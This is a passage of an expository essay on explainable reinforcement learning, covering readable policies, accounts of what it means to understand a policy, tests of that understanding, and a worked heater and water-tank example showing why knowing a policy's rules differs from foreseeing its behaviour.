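# Explaining Reinforcement Learning Behaviour to Domain Experts: When Is a Policy Understandable?

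## Policies, readable rules and the experts who must judge them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps. At each step the program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many attempts it learns to act in ways that maximize the total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Researchers have trained policies to play video games, drive cars, cool buildings and propose medical treatments.

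Most of the people who would have to answer for such systems are doctors, pilots, power grid dispatchers and building managers rather than computer scientists. They are "domain experts", meaning people skilled in the work that the policy does. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to make policies understandable, most commonly by writing them in a readable form, such as a short list of rules. The central question is whether an expert who reads those rules can predict what the system will do, especially in conditions that nobody planned for.

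### A heater and its policy

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) sets up the problem of heating an office in winter in the standard way, using simulated buildings in Pittsburgh and Tucson. The **state** is the situation the controller is in, and its **features** are the measured quantities: the room temperature, the weather outside and the number of people in the room. The **action** is a thermostat setting, a whole number from 15 to 23 °C, which the controller chooses every 15 minutes. The **dynamics** are how the room responds, for instance how fast it warms at a given setting on a windy day.

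The **reward** subtracts points for discomfort and energy use. The comfortable range in winter is 20 to 23.5 °C. While people are in the room, it subtracts 0.99 points for each degree outside that range and 0.01 points for each degree the setting is above "off". When the room is empty, there is no penalty for discomfort, and each degree above "off" subtracts a full point.

A policy, usually written π, takes a state *s* and returns an action: π(*s*) = *a*. Running it produces a **trajectory**, the chain of states and actions that follows from some starting point. The **return** is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

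r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training aims to maximize the return, so the best action can look wrong when it is taken. Suppose the office is at 16 °C just before opening and warms by one degree per step once the heating is on, and that a thermostat setting of 15 counts as "off". A controller that waits for people to arrive leaves them 4, then 3, 2 and 1 degrees short of comfort, which loses 9.9 points. Setting the thermostat to 17 one step earlier loses 2 points immediately, with no benefit at that step, but then spares the occupants four degree-steps of cold, worth almost 4 points. With γ at 1, heating early therefore gives the higher return.

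### Networks and readable forms

Most current policies are neural networks. A network multiplies the features by learned weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a nonlinear function, and repeats this layer by layer until it outputs an action. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) argue in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* that people understand so little of these networks because of their millions of parameters and nonlinear steps. An engineer can inspect every weight, but no single weight represents a concept such as "the room is too cold".

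A working controller may also contain more than a network. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane that ran the cooling plants of two real facilities. Every five minutes, it takes in 50 measurements and sets 12 controls. Its networks only predict the consequences of actions. The controller samples about 100,000 candidate actions, discards those it predicts will break a constraint, and scores the rest. To understand this policy, an expert would have to understand the search as well as the networks.

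A readable policy avoids all this by its form. Here is an invented policy for the office heater as a decision tree with three endings:

```
Is anyone in the room?
├─ no  → set 15 °C
└─ yes → Is the room below 20 °C?
         ├─ yes → set 22 °C
         └─ no  → set 20 °C
```

The same policy as an if-then list, in which the first line that applies settles the matter:

```
1. If nobody is in the room, set 15 °C.
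2. Otherwise, if the room is below 20 °C, set 22 °C.
3. Otherwise, set 20 °C.
```

And as a short program:

```
def setting(people, temperature):
    if people == 0:
        return 15
    if temperature < 20:
        return 22
    return 20
```

All three give the same setting in every state. Programs can also contain loops and sequences of steps, so they can express more than a plain tree but may be harder to follow.

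A tree's size affects how understandable it is at least as much as its form does. *SPOT* (2025), which presents a method for finding good tree policies, calls a tree simulatable (a person can follow the path to a decision by hand) if its depth or number of leaves is limited. An and colleagues call their heating trees "fully interpretable" because each branching point compares one feature with one threshold. Their tree for Pittsburgh has 1,199 nodes and the one for Tucson has 3,291. An engineer could still trace a single state through either tree, in about a dozen questions if the tree is well balanced, but checking the whole tree by hand would be much harder. It took a verification algorithm to find the 88 nodes in the Tucson tree that failed a very basic check, that a room already too cold should get a setting above its current temperature.

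Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and separates intrinsic methods, which make the policy readable by design, from post-hoc methods, which generate an explanation after training and leave the policy unchanged. *TREX* (2026) gives the other common distinction, between global explanations of a policy's overall behaviour and local explanations of one decision. Saulières counts 88 works on readable policies, of which 54 cover learning the readable form directly and 34 cover distillation, which means training it to copy an opaque policy. Decision trees are the most common readable form.

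Saulières groups decision trees copied from a network with the readable policies, whereas Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, list them as post-hoc. An expert needs to know whether the tree or the network is choosing the actions. An and colleagues install the tree itself, so an expert who reads it is reading the policy in control. If the network stays in control and the tree only describes it, an expert can follow every rule correctly and still be wrong about the next action.

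### Explaining a sequence of decisions

A classifier, such as a program that labels a scan as healthy or diseased, deals with one case at a time. A policy also turns a set of features into one output at each step, and Gajcin and Dusparic note that researchers have therefore applied explanation methods for classifiers to policies. These methods are poorly suited to a policy that runs for more than one step.

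In reinforcement learning, actions change later inputs. The heater's setting now determines the temperature it will face in a quarter of an hour, whereas a wrong label on one patient's scan doesn't change the next patient's scan. According to *SPOT*, this is why one cannot fit a tree to a fixed table of states and actions, since the tree's quality also depends on the environment's dynamics. This also complicates explanations. Gajcin and Dusparic imagine an agent in a grid that must collect a key and open the lock of the same colour, with some risky ice on the way. The reason it steps right may lie in the past (it picked up the blue key earlier), in the future (the blue lock is in that direction), or in a preference for speed over safety.

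Rewards also come late. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) treats this delay between cause and effect as what sets the field apart from the rest of explainable machine learning. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that an explanation built from the policy alone is insufficient, because an agent may take an action only to make a later one possible. Delays can also differ greatly within one plant. In the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues worked on, a change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, while the order in which the chillers switched on and off could change only every few weeks. The team did not let the reinforcement learning system control that order.

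Finally, there is often no single correct action, whereas a scan has a true label, at least in principle. In the submarine video game Seaquest, *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) compares firing now with waiting. Waiting delays the reward slightly, and after that the two choices no longer differ, so an explanation that made firing sound necessary would mislead. But variation can also be a problem. An and colleagues ran an existing heating controller ten times through the same simulated day with identical weather. At one moment, it had more than a 10% chance of choosing each of the highest and lowest settings, 22 °C and 15 °C. They argue that the two choices cannot both be right, since they use different amounts of energy. An expert who sees an unfamiliar action therefore cannot tell from the action alone whether it is a mistake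 or an equally good alternative.

Saulières counts only 13 works that explain sequences, compared with 176 that explain whole policies and 90 that explain single actions, and suspects that this is because researchers followed the example of classifiers.

### The expert's three jobs

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes the experts in power grids, railways and air traffic. In air traffic, human operators are ultimately responsible for safety. What they must foresee depends on whether their job is to approve a policy before use, supervise it, or take over from it.

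Approving a policy means judging in advance how it will behave across the conditions it may meet. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two prototype controllers on an adapted version of the basic course for trainees at NATS, the British air traffic service. Neither prototype used reinforcement learning, but the approval problem is the same. Hawk is a decision tree of rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses numerical optimisation to search for efficient flight paths. Instructors watched each prototype handle three half-hour simulations and wrote reports, which a certified assessor used to assign grades.

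Both failed on safety, although no aircraft came too close to another in any exercise. Trainees learn a stricter standard, under which a controller's instructions should keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, whatever the weather does and however slowly a pilot responds. The instructors noted six occasions on which Hawk had not ensured this. After revisions, Hawk passed on planning, coordination and general controlling but failed on safety again. The instructors were therefore grading what could have happened as well as what did, based on ninety minutes of traffic. They judged by watching, and the procedure did not include reading Hawk's rules, although these were readable.

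**Supervising** is narrower and more hurried. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a power-grid dispatcher who monitors the network at five-minute intervals and tries to predict congestion a few hours ahead. The AI system recommends a remedy, with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher accepts it, asks for an explanation, or looks for a better one, running a simulation by hand if necessary. The dispatcher can ignore most of what the policy might do in other states, but must judge where this action leads from the current state. The EU's AI Act provides for a similar role for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, suppliers must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation.

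**Taking over** may be necessary when supervision reveals a fault. Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators of automated industrial processes are left to monitor the system and, if it goes wrong, call someone more experienced or step in themselves. To step in well, an operator must recognise early enough that the policy's next few actions will not correct the problem, and then work from a state shaped by its earlier actions. Luo and colleagues faced a mild form of this carry-over when they alternated daily between their learned controller and the plant's ordinary one. They discarded the first two hours of data after every switch so that one controller's effects would not be attributed to the other.

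### Action prediction, outcome prediction and validation

"Foreseeing what the system will do" can mean several things, and an expert may manage one of them and fail at another.

**Action prediction** is saying what the policy will do next in a given state. This is trivial for the office heater. If one person is present and the temperature is 18 °C, the setting will be 22. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend action prediction as a test of explanations because it is easy to check. They point out that readable policies have an advantage on this test, since people can run them in their heads. They also warn that it may be of little use in practice. Agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, and a person who predicts each one correctly may still not understand the larger pattern.

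**Outcome prediction** is saying what will have happened after the policy has run for many steps, such as whether the office will be comfortable by half past nine on a frosty Monday. Under the rules, the heater stays at 15 °C until somebody walks in. How cold the room is by then, and how long it takes to warm up, depends on the walls, the weather and the boiler, none of which appears in the three lines. Gyevnar and Towers list goal prediction as a separate test, and a person can know that a controller's goal is comfort without knowing whether it will achieve it.

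**Validation** is judging whether everything that a policy permits is what its users want. The office rules let any room where the sensor detects no one fall to 15 °C, including a room full of tropical seedlings or an occupied room where the sensor has failed. A reader may be able to predict the setting correctly in both cases but never think to ask about either. The same difficulty arises with a specification, a formal statement of which trajectories are allowed.

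Luo and colleagues asked building managers what their cooling system must never do. The managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a constraint, but they found it very hard to list all the constraints in advance in mathematical form, which nobody had asked them to do before. The eventual list had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements. Some combinations of the action constraints left the controller with no permissible action, and some limits on measurements were so tight that the plant's ordinary controller had been breaking them too.

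## What it could mean to understand a policy

Suppose the office heater from the previous section runs on its three rules, which set 15 °C for an empty room and 20 or 22 °C for an occupied one. The building manager knows these rules. One Monday in January the staff arrive at eight to a room at 15 °C, and after a quarter of an hour they go to the canteen to warm up. The sensor detects an empty room, so the setting drops back to 15 °C. Half an hour later the staff return to a room as cold as before, and soon leave again. The office only warms up once a long meeting at ten keeps everybody in it. The manager could have given the correct setting at every moment of that morning, but is astonished that the office stayed cold for so long. The caretaker could not state any of the rules, but had told people on Friday to bring coats because cold Mondays always go like this.

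Philosophers and computer scientists would disagree about which of these two people understands the policy, and some would add that neither needs to. The five main accounts of what it means to understand a policy lead to different ways of testing whether a doctor or a power-grid dispatcher understands one.

### Following the rules

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. The strictest definition Lipton proposed is **simulatability**, which means that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Given an input and the model's parameters, they should be able to work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time.

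Understanding a policy written as a decision tree involves two abilities. To work out one action, a reader follows a single path from the top of the tree to an ending, so the effort grows with the tree's depth. To take in the whole policy, the reader has to cover every path, and the number of paths can double with each extra level. A full tree of yes-or-no questions has 8 endings at depth 3 and 4,096 at depth 12. Tracing one state through the deeper tree takes four times as many questions, while reading the whole tree means covering 512 times as many endings. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) applies both senses of understanding to reinforcement learning, using computer measurements as proxies for the two kinds of effort.

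Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently readable. A compact neural network may be more transparent than a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules. A weaker property, decomposability, requires only that each part of the model have a plain meaning. For example, one node in a medical decision tree might pick out patients with high blood pressure. An and colleagues built a heating tree for Tucson that has this property at every node, although the tree is far too large to understand as a whole.

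*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for insisting on readable models. Rudin writes about classifiers in courts and hospitals, but the argument also applies to policies. A separate explanation of an opaque model cannot match it perfectly, because if it did, the explanation could replace the model. Every such explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% of cases to distrust.

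An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a score that used only those two could have produced the same pattern.

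A readable model needs no separate explanation, and its readers can see what it leaves out. A judge who could read COMPAS would see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and could allow for that. Similarly, the building manager can see that the heater does not use weather data. Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful features. A three-rule list that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

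The manager meets even the strict version of simulatability and was still astonished, which is a problem for this account. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) quotes Alan Turing's remark that machines "take me by surprise with great frequency". Turing's explanation was that he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry. People who are able to work something out can still be surprised if they don't do it, and they have to suspect that a case is interesting before they work it out.

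Understanding a policy may also take more than working through its steps. The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* distinguishes stepping through a procedure from having a theory of how it works. Its example is Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program samples many possible continuations before it moves. Nobody can run such a search in their head, but a person who knows how it works could carry out an example on paper, given enough time. Someone who had stared at a network's weights for hours would have no such theory to use once they could no longer see the numbers.

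A readable model helps the manager fix the problem once it has come as a surprise. Rudin gives troubleshooting as one of the two main reasons for wanting a readable model, and here the manager would find the cause in the first rule within minutes and could fix it, perhaps by adding an hour's delay before the heating drops. The caretaker can only advise people to wear coats. This would be a large advantage if it came earlier, but I think it comes too late for an expert who must approve a policy, because they need to know about the cold Mondays before any have happened.

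### Seeing what follows without calculating

Carl Hempel, a leading philosopher of scientific explanation, regarded understanding as a subjective by-product of science that was of no interest to the philosophy of science. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, disagreed and tied understanding to a skill that other people can observe. In the wording of de Regt's later book, a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context "if they can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations".

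The kinetic theory of gases shows what de Regt and Dieks mean. Someone who pictures a gas as a swarm of tiny moving particles can see that heating it in a sealed container must raise the pressure, because faster particles strike the walls harder and more often. They need a calculation only to find the exact pressure. This nearly reverses Lipton's strict account, in which a reader understands a model by being able to do every calculation, because de Regt and Dieks count seeing the result without calculating as understanding.

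De Regt builds a full definition on this, in which scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) points out that the test of intelligibility is sufficient but not necessary, so a theory may be intelligible without passing it. Which theories are intelligible depends on the skills of the people who use them and can change over time.

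De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, extend the criterion from theories to devices. A device is intelligible to a person who can recognise the characteristic consequences of its operation without operating it. They had physical devices such as lasers in mind, and think that software would need further theoretical work. Still, the criterion is close to what approving a policy requires. It also covers more than the policy's rules, since the cold Mondays come partly from the habits of office workers who feel cold.

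By this standard the caretaker looks better than the manager, but the caretaker might foresee the cold Mondays because of a mistaken belief that the boiler runs on a timer and starts at ten. A review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* raises this kind of worry. Just-so stories, made up to fit the known facts, seem able to meet all of de Regt's conditions, and it is hard to see why they should count as understanding.

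De Regt would accept part of this. His *Scientific understanding*, which asks whether understanding requires truth, argues that understanding is a skill in using a theory to generate predictions, and that scientists gain it from idealised and even fictional models. An engineer who treats the office as a single box of evenly warm air is also using a helpful fiction. De Regt could also reply that the timer story doesn't fit the evidence. If a cleaner worked in the office from five o'clock one Monday, the heater would have it warm by eight, and the caretaker would be wrong. But nobody has seen such a Monday, and the timer story fits all the evidence the caretaker has.

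### Asking what would have happened otherwise

The cleaner is a question about a situation that differs from the usual one, and a third account makes the ability to answer such questions the core of explanation. In Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, Intervention*, an example from physics is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. At distance *r* from a wire with charge λ per unit of length, the strength of the field is

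E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where ε₀ is a constant. One can use this to show that the field was to be expected, which is roughly what Hempel asked of an explanation. One can also use it to show how the field would have differed: at twice the distance it would be half as strong, and with twice the charge it would be twice as strong. For Woodward this second use is what makes the derivation explanatory. It places what happened among the alternatives and identifies what the difference depends on.

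Hitchcock and Woodward require each change to be an idealised intervention, one that affects the outcome only through the variable being changed. Sending twenty people into the office wouldn't show how much the sensor reading matters to the temperature, because their bodies would also warm the room. Triggering the sensor in an empty room would be a proper intervention. Woodward's later book *Making Things Happen* makes the possibility of intervention essential to causation as well as to explanation.

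Understanding comes in degrees. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, proposes a rough measure of its depth based on how many what-if questions a person can answer and how varied those questions are. Barman and colleagues arrange questions in three levels. A what-question asks for information, a why-question for an explanation, and a what-if question for the use of that explanation in changed circumstances. They keep the lower two levels because a person who can say why something happened may still be unable to say what would happen if the circumstances changed, and would appear to understand nothing on a test with only what-if questions.

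Neither the manager nor the caretaker can answer every question. The manager can say what the setting would be if the room were at 19 °C, or if the sensor broke. The caretaker can say how Monday would go in mild weather. Each would fail some of the other's questions, and the caretaker would fail the one about the cleaner. This seems to me the fairest of the five verdicts because it shows what each person lacks. The manager needs to know more about the building, and the caretaker more about the controller.

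Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that the interventionist account puts too few limits on which variables an explanation may use. If answering more what-if questions always makes an explanation better, then the most detailed explanation should be the best, and the best explanation of a neural network would be its complete list of weights. That list determines what the network would do in every state, but it is useless to a doctor. Franklin-Hall also argues that attempts to favour simpler explanations end up selecting ones so general that they are almost empty.

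A natural solution is to let a person's job determine which questions they must be able to answer. De Jong and De Haro observe that a taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but not to repair it. In their scheme, people who design a device need to answer what-if questions about its structure, people who operate it need to answer them about its performance, and people looking for new uses need to answer them about its suitability for a purpose. A power-grid dispatcher who supervises a policy would need answers in terms of line loads and switching actions, and could ignore the weights. This makes the account usable but gives up a single standard of understanding for everyone, so two studies could both report that people "understood" a policy after asking them quite different questions.

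### Knowing its goals and its reasons

People often predict what others will do without knowing how their brains work. They consider what the other person wants and believes, and assume that the person will act fairly sensibly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance in his 1987 book of that name and argued that it also works for machines. One can predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but both methods are too slow to use during a game. It is much quicker to assume that the computer will make a good move and look for one.

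Dennett also told of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Nothing in the program corresponded to that sentence, yet it was an accurate and useful summary of how the program played, and someone reading the code line by line could have missed it. This is a serious objection to treating rules as all there is to understand.

The stance suits reinforcement learning unusually well because training pushes a policy towards a goal, a high return. Someone who knows that a learned controller aims for comfort from eight o'clock could guess that it would heat the empty office beforehand. Gyevnar and Towers note that people readily ascribe intentions to autonomous agents anyway.

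Tim Miller's 2019 survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* adds an account of what makes a good reason, based on research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, not every cause of it, and they often leave the alternative unstated. Suppose a treatment policy recommends more fluid for a patient with low blood pressure. A doctor who asks why may mean "rather than a drug to raise the pressure" or "rather than waiting an hour", and the two questions have different answers. A good answer gives the few facts that separate the two options. To explain why the heater was set to 15 °C rather than 22 °C, it is enough to say that the sensor found nobody in the room.

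Reasons of this sort are easy to produce and can be false. Lipton describes a system in which one program learned to choose actions for the highest return, while a second learned to describe the strategy in words. The second was trained to match human players' explanations, so its accounts could be plausible without describing how the first program chose. But anyone can test the contrast. If the heater chose 15 °C because the room was empty, putting somebody in the room should change the setting to 22 °C.

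Goals raise a different difficulty. Someone who knew only that the heater was there to keep the staff comfortable would have wrongly predicted a warm office on Monday morning. The stance assumes that the system is good at achieving its goal, so it is least reliable where the system is bad at it. Dennett knew this, and held that when a machine malfunctions we have to go back to its design or its physics. He also thought that attributing goals to a system is justified only if it helps us predict what the system will do. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, for example, predicts nothing that people didn't already know about lecterns. This defence seems right, but it means that an overseer needs some way to notice when the assumption of competence no longer holds, and knowing the goal alone doesn't provide one.

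### Whether tested reliability is enough

One could also argue that none of this matters much. The cold Mondays would have shown up in a winter's log of office temperatures, without the manager's reading of the rules or the caretaker's timer. Lipton notes that if trust in a model simply means confidence that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability serves no purpose.

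In the 2020 paper *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretable" and related terms have no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those goals. People can justify relying on an algorithm by its record, and they can check its results for discrimination. On this view, people who insist on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem.

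Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although how it works remains uncertain. Plausible theories of how treatments work have also led doctors to do harm. When knowledge of causes is patchy, as it often is in medicine, London thinks it matters more to verify that a system gets its results than to explain how.

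Krenn and colleagues have an opposing intuition. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment, and argue that scientists would still not be satisfied, because they want to understand where the predictions come from. That may be true of scientists, but London's argument is about doctors, and a doctor with forty patients might be satisfied with the oracle.

A more damaging objection is that no real system has the oracle's guarantee. Lipton describes a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues trained to predict deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the hospital's records this was correct, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would get less of it, and the prediction would become false. The model would have passed a test on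 the records, but a doctor who saw the rule "asthma lowers the risk" would have objected immediately.

London's side can reply that this was the wrong test. Nobody approves a drug from old records alone, and a trial of the model in actual use would have found the problem. I think this is correct, and it applies even more strongly to policies, because their actions change the states they later meet. But a trial only covers the conditions that occur during it. Lipton observes that people start asking for interpretability when the formal measure of success no longer matches what matters in actual use, for instance because the environment has changed since training. Reliability is therefore a good substitute for understanding while conditions stay the same, but a poor one in the unexpected conditions that an overseer is there to handle. The caretaker's foresight has the same limit because it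 also relies on a record.

### Turning the accounts into tests

Claims that a model is interpretable have often rested on the feeling that "you'll know it when you see it", according to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Barman and colleagues argue instead for testing understanding as schools do, by asking questions rather than inspecting brains. Simulatability is straightforward to test this way. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured it as the share of multiple-choice questions about a formula's output that people answered correctly. The same survey asked how the formula would behave as one variable moved through a range of values, a simple what-if question.

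Gyevnar and Towers have catalogued objective tests of whether a person understands a policy. In each test, the person does a task that an experimenter can mark right or wrong. Most of the tests correspond to one of the accounts above.

| Test | What the person has to do | Closest account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-action prediction | Say what the policy will do next in a given state | Following the rules | Guessing may be easy, and the test is hard to run where there are very many possible actions |
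| Counterfactual prediction | Find a change to the state that would alter the action | What-if questions | Computing the smallest such change is expensive |
| Goal prediction | Pick the policy's overall goal from a list | Goals and reasons | Researchers must train a policy for each goal on the list |
| Sub-goal prediction | Say what the policy is working towards over its next few actions | Goals and reasons | Nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal |
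| Task completion | Do a job together with the policy, for a score | Reliability, of the pair | A team can score well without any explanation |

A small grid world illustrates the tests. In it, a policy controls a soldier who protects a farmer from skeletons. For goal prediction, researchers write several reward functions that don't overlap and train a policy on each. Participants then have to say which policy they are looking at. The options might include protecting the farmer, killing skeletons and dying as soon as possible. The last option catches people who assume the policy is sensible instead of looking at its behaviour. An example of a sub-goal is crossing the nearest bridge. In the counterfactual test, a participant might have to work out that the soldier would attack the nearest skeleton first if the farmer stood three squares closer.

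Some explanations would contain the answers to a test. An experimenter can't test next-action prediction with an explanation that names the next action, or use the counterfactual test on an explanation that consists of counterfactuals. Readable policies still have an advantage in the counterfactual test, because a reader can check any proposed change against the rules. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest measuring mental effort by how long people take to answer, but warn that these times are very noisy.

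The manager would do well on all of these tests that involve prediction, because the three rules are enough to work out next actions and counterfactual changes, and the goal is obvious. But none of the tests includes the question of what state the office would be in after two hours, which the manager got wrong. Predicting the next *N* actions comes closest, but it would only work if the experimenter also made the participant predict the staff's comings and goings. The catalogue has no separate test for the foresight that de Regt and Dieks describe.

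Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah sort what users need to know about an AI system into three levels, drawing on situation awareness research, which began with pilots. **Perception** is knowing what the system is doing, **comprehension** is knowing why, and **prediction** is knowing what it will do next or in other circumstances. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) use these levels to argue that validation requires a strong ability to predict. Like software engineers, they distinguish validation from verification, which only checks that a system meets its stated requirements. An engineer could verify that the heater never chooses a setting below 15 °C. Whether 15 °C is acceptable in an office with people coming and going is a validation question, and the manager could have raised it in advance only by predicting what would happen on the Monday.

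The manager has the first two levels and lacks part of the third. The caretaker has much of the third but hardly any of the second, so not everyone reaches the levels in order. Ylikoski accepts that people can control or anticipate a thing without being able to put their knowledge into words, and holds that only science insists that they state the principles. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, also separates understanding why something happens from other kinds of understanding, including the practical kind, and considers it unsettled how they relate. Being able to anticipate a familiar system without explaining it, as the caretaker does, may be enough to supervise it. But a person who has to approve a new system and defend that decision to others needs reasons they can check.

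### Why people's own ratings are not enough

The easiest way to find out whether people understand a policy is to ask them. Gyevnar and Towers report that studies of explainable reinforcement learning seldom involve people, and that those that do tend to ask them to rate how clear or satisfying an explanation is. These ratings are useful for learning what people prefer, but they can vary with the wording of the question and with who is answering. Researchers have also claimed success from good ratings without testing whether the explanation helped anyone do a task.

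Experiments by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, described by Ylikoski, provide direct evidence that people misjudge their own understanding. Participants first rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood various devices. They then explained in detail how some of them worked and rated their original knowledge again. Next, they answered questions that experts considered central to each device, gave another rating, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves a last time. The ratings fell sharply over these steps, and many participants were shocked at how little they had known.

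The effect was mainly confined to explanations. People were about right when they rated their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures. A list of rules is a procedure, so the manager was probably justified in feeling sure of the rules. The danger is that this confidence spreads to the behaviour of the whole heating system, because people are bad at judging how well they understand that sort of thing. Keil suggests several causes, one of which applies directly to readable policies. People may credit themselves with knowledge that they are reading off the object in front of them. Someone with a short decision tree on the screen can answer every question about it and feel that the answers came from understanding. Keil also points out that people rarely have to give explanations, so they get little practice in discovering that they can't.

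Researchers who want participants to rate their own understanding of a policy would do better to ask after participants have tried to predict or explain what it does. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, participants first lowered their ratings after trying to give an explanation.

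## Why knowing the rules is not the same as foreseeing the behaviour

The building manager in the previous section could work out every setting of the office heater but did not foresee the cold Mondays. The office's temperature depended on more than the heater's three rules, so reading them more carefully would have helped little. The same difficulty arises with any readable policy, however short.

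### The policy is one part of a loop

Simulatability, as Kohler and colleagues measure it, covers a single pass, from features to an action. Behaviour comes from repeating the pass, with each action helping to produce the next state:

s(t+1) = f( s(t), π( φ( s(t) ) ) )

Here s(t) is the state at step t, π is the policy and f is the dynamics. The function φ extracts the features, turning the real situation into the measurements the policy takes as input. Feeding the result back into the right-hand side gives the state two steps ahead. Predicting a hundred steps ahead requires applying all three functions a hundred times.

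A person who has read the policy knows π, but the dynamics f depend on the pipes, the patient or the weather, and φ depends on the sensors and the software behind them. Two systems with the same π can behave quite differently because they differ in f or φ, and nobody can tell from π alone which system they have. Small errors can also build up as the loop repeats. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can withstand small disturbances at every step and still end up in an unsafe state after many steps.

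### A tank with a one-line rule

In an invented example, a policy runs a water tank's pump whenever the level reads below 50 and keeps it off otherwise. The pump adds 8 units per step and the town uses 3, so the level rises by 5 when the pump is on and falls by 3 when it is off. All levels are whole numbers.

With a good sensor, a tank that starts between 47 and 54 stays in that range forever. If the level is 47, 48 or 49, the pump comes on and the next level is between 52 and 54. If it is between 50 and 54, the pump goes off and the next level is between 47 and 51. For example, a level of 50 is followed by 47, 52, 49, 54, 51, 48, 53 and then 50 again.

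Now leave the rule and the pump alone, but let the sensor give the level of four steps ago. (Strictly, the state must then include the last few levels, so that φ can pick out the old one.) When the true level first drops below 50, it is at 47, 48 or 49. The pump stays off for four more steps, which costs another 12 units, so the trough is between 35 and 37. On the way up, the level first reaches 50 or more somewhere between 50 and 54. The pump stays on for four more steps and adds another 20, so the peak is between 70 and 74. After the first swing the peaks settle between 70 and 72. Here are some moments from one settled swing:

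| Step | True level | Reading | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 49 | on |
| 3 | 52 | 40 | on |
| 7 | 72 | 52 | off |
| 15 | 48 | 60 | off |
| 19 | 36 | 48 | on |

Someone watching the readings would correctly predict what the pump does in every row. But a tank that holds only 65 units would still overflow on each swing.

In the second change, the sensor works again but demand rises to 9. The pump delivers only 8, so the tank now loses one unit a step even when the pump is on. From a level of 52, the pump goes off for one step and the level drops to 43. The pump then stays on, and the tank is empty 44 steps after the start. The reader again predicts every action correctly, but a long run of "pump on" looks like a tank that is filling up. No rule could have prevented this, because the pump cannot meet the demand even if it is always on.

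In both cases, this reader would score 100% on a test of action prediction but fail a test of outcome prediction. The policy doesn't contain the numbers needed to predict the outcomes (8, 3, 9 and the four-step delay).

### When the reader knows the dynamics as well

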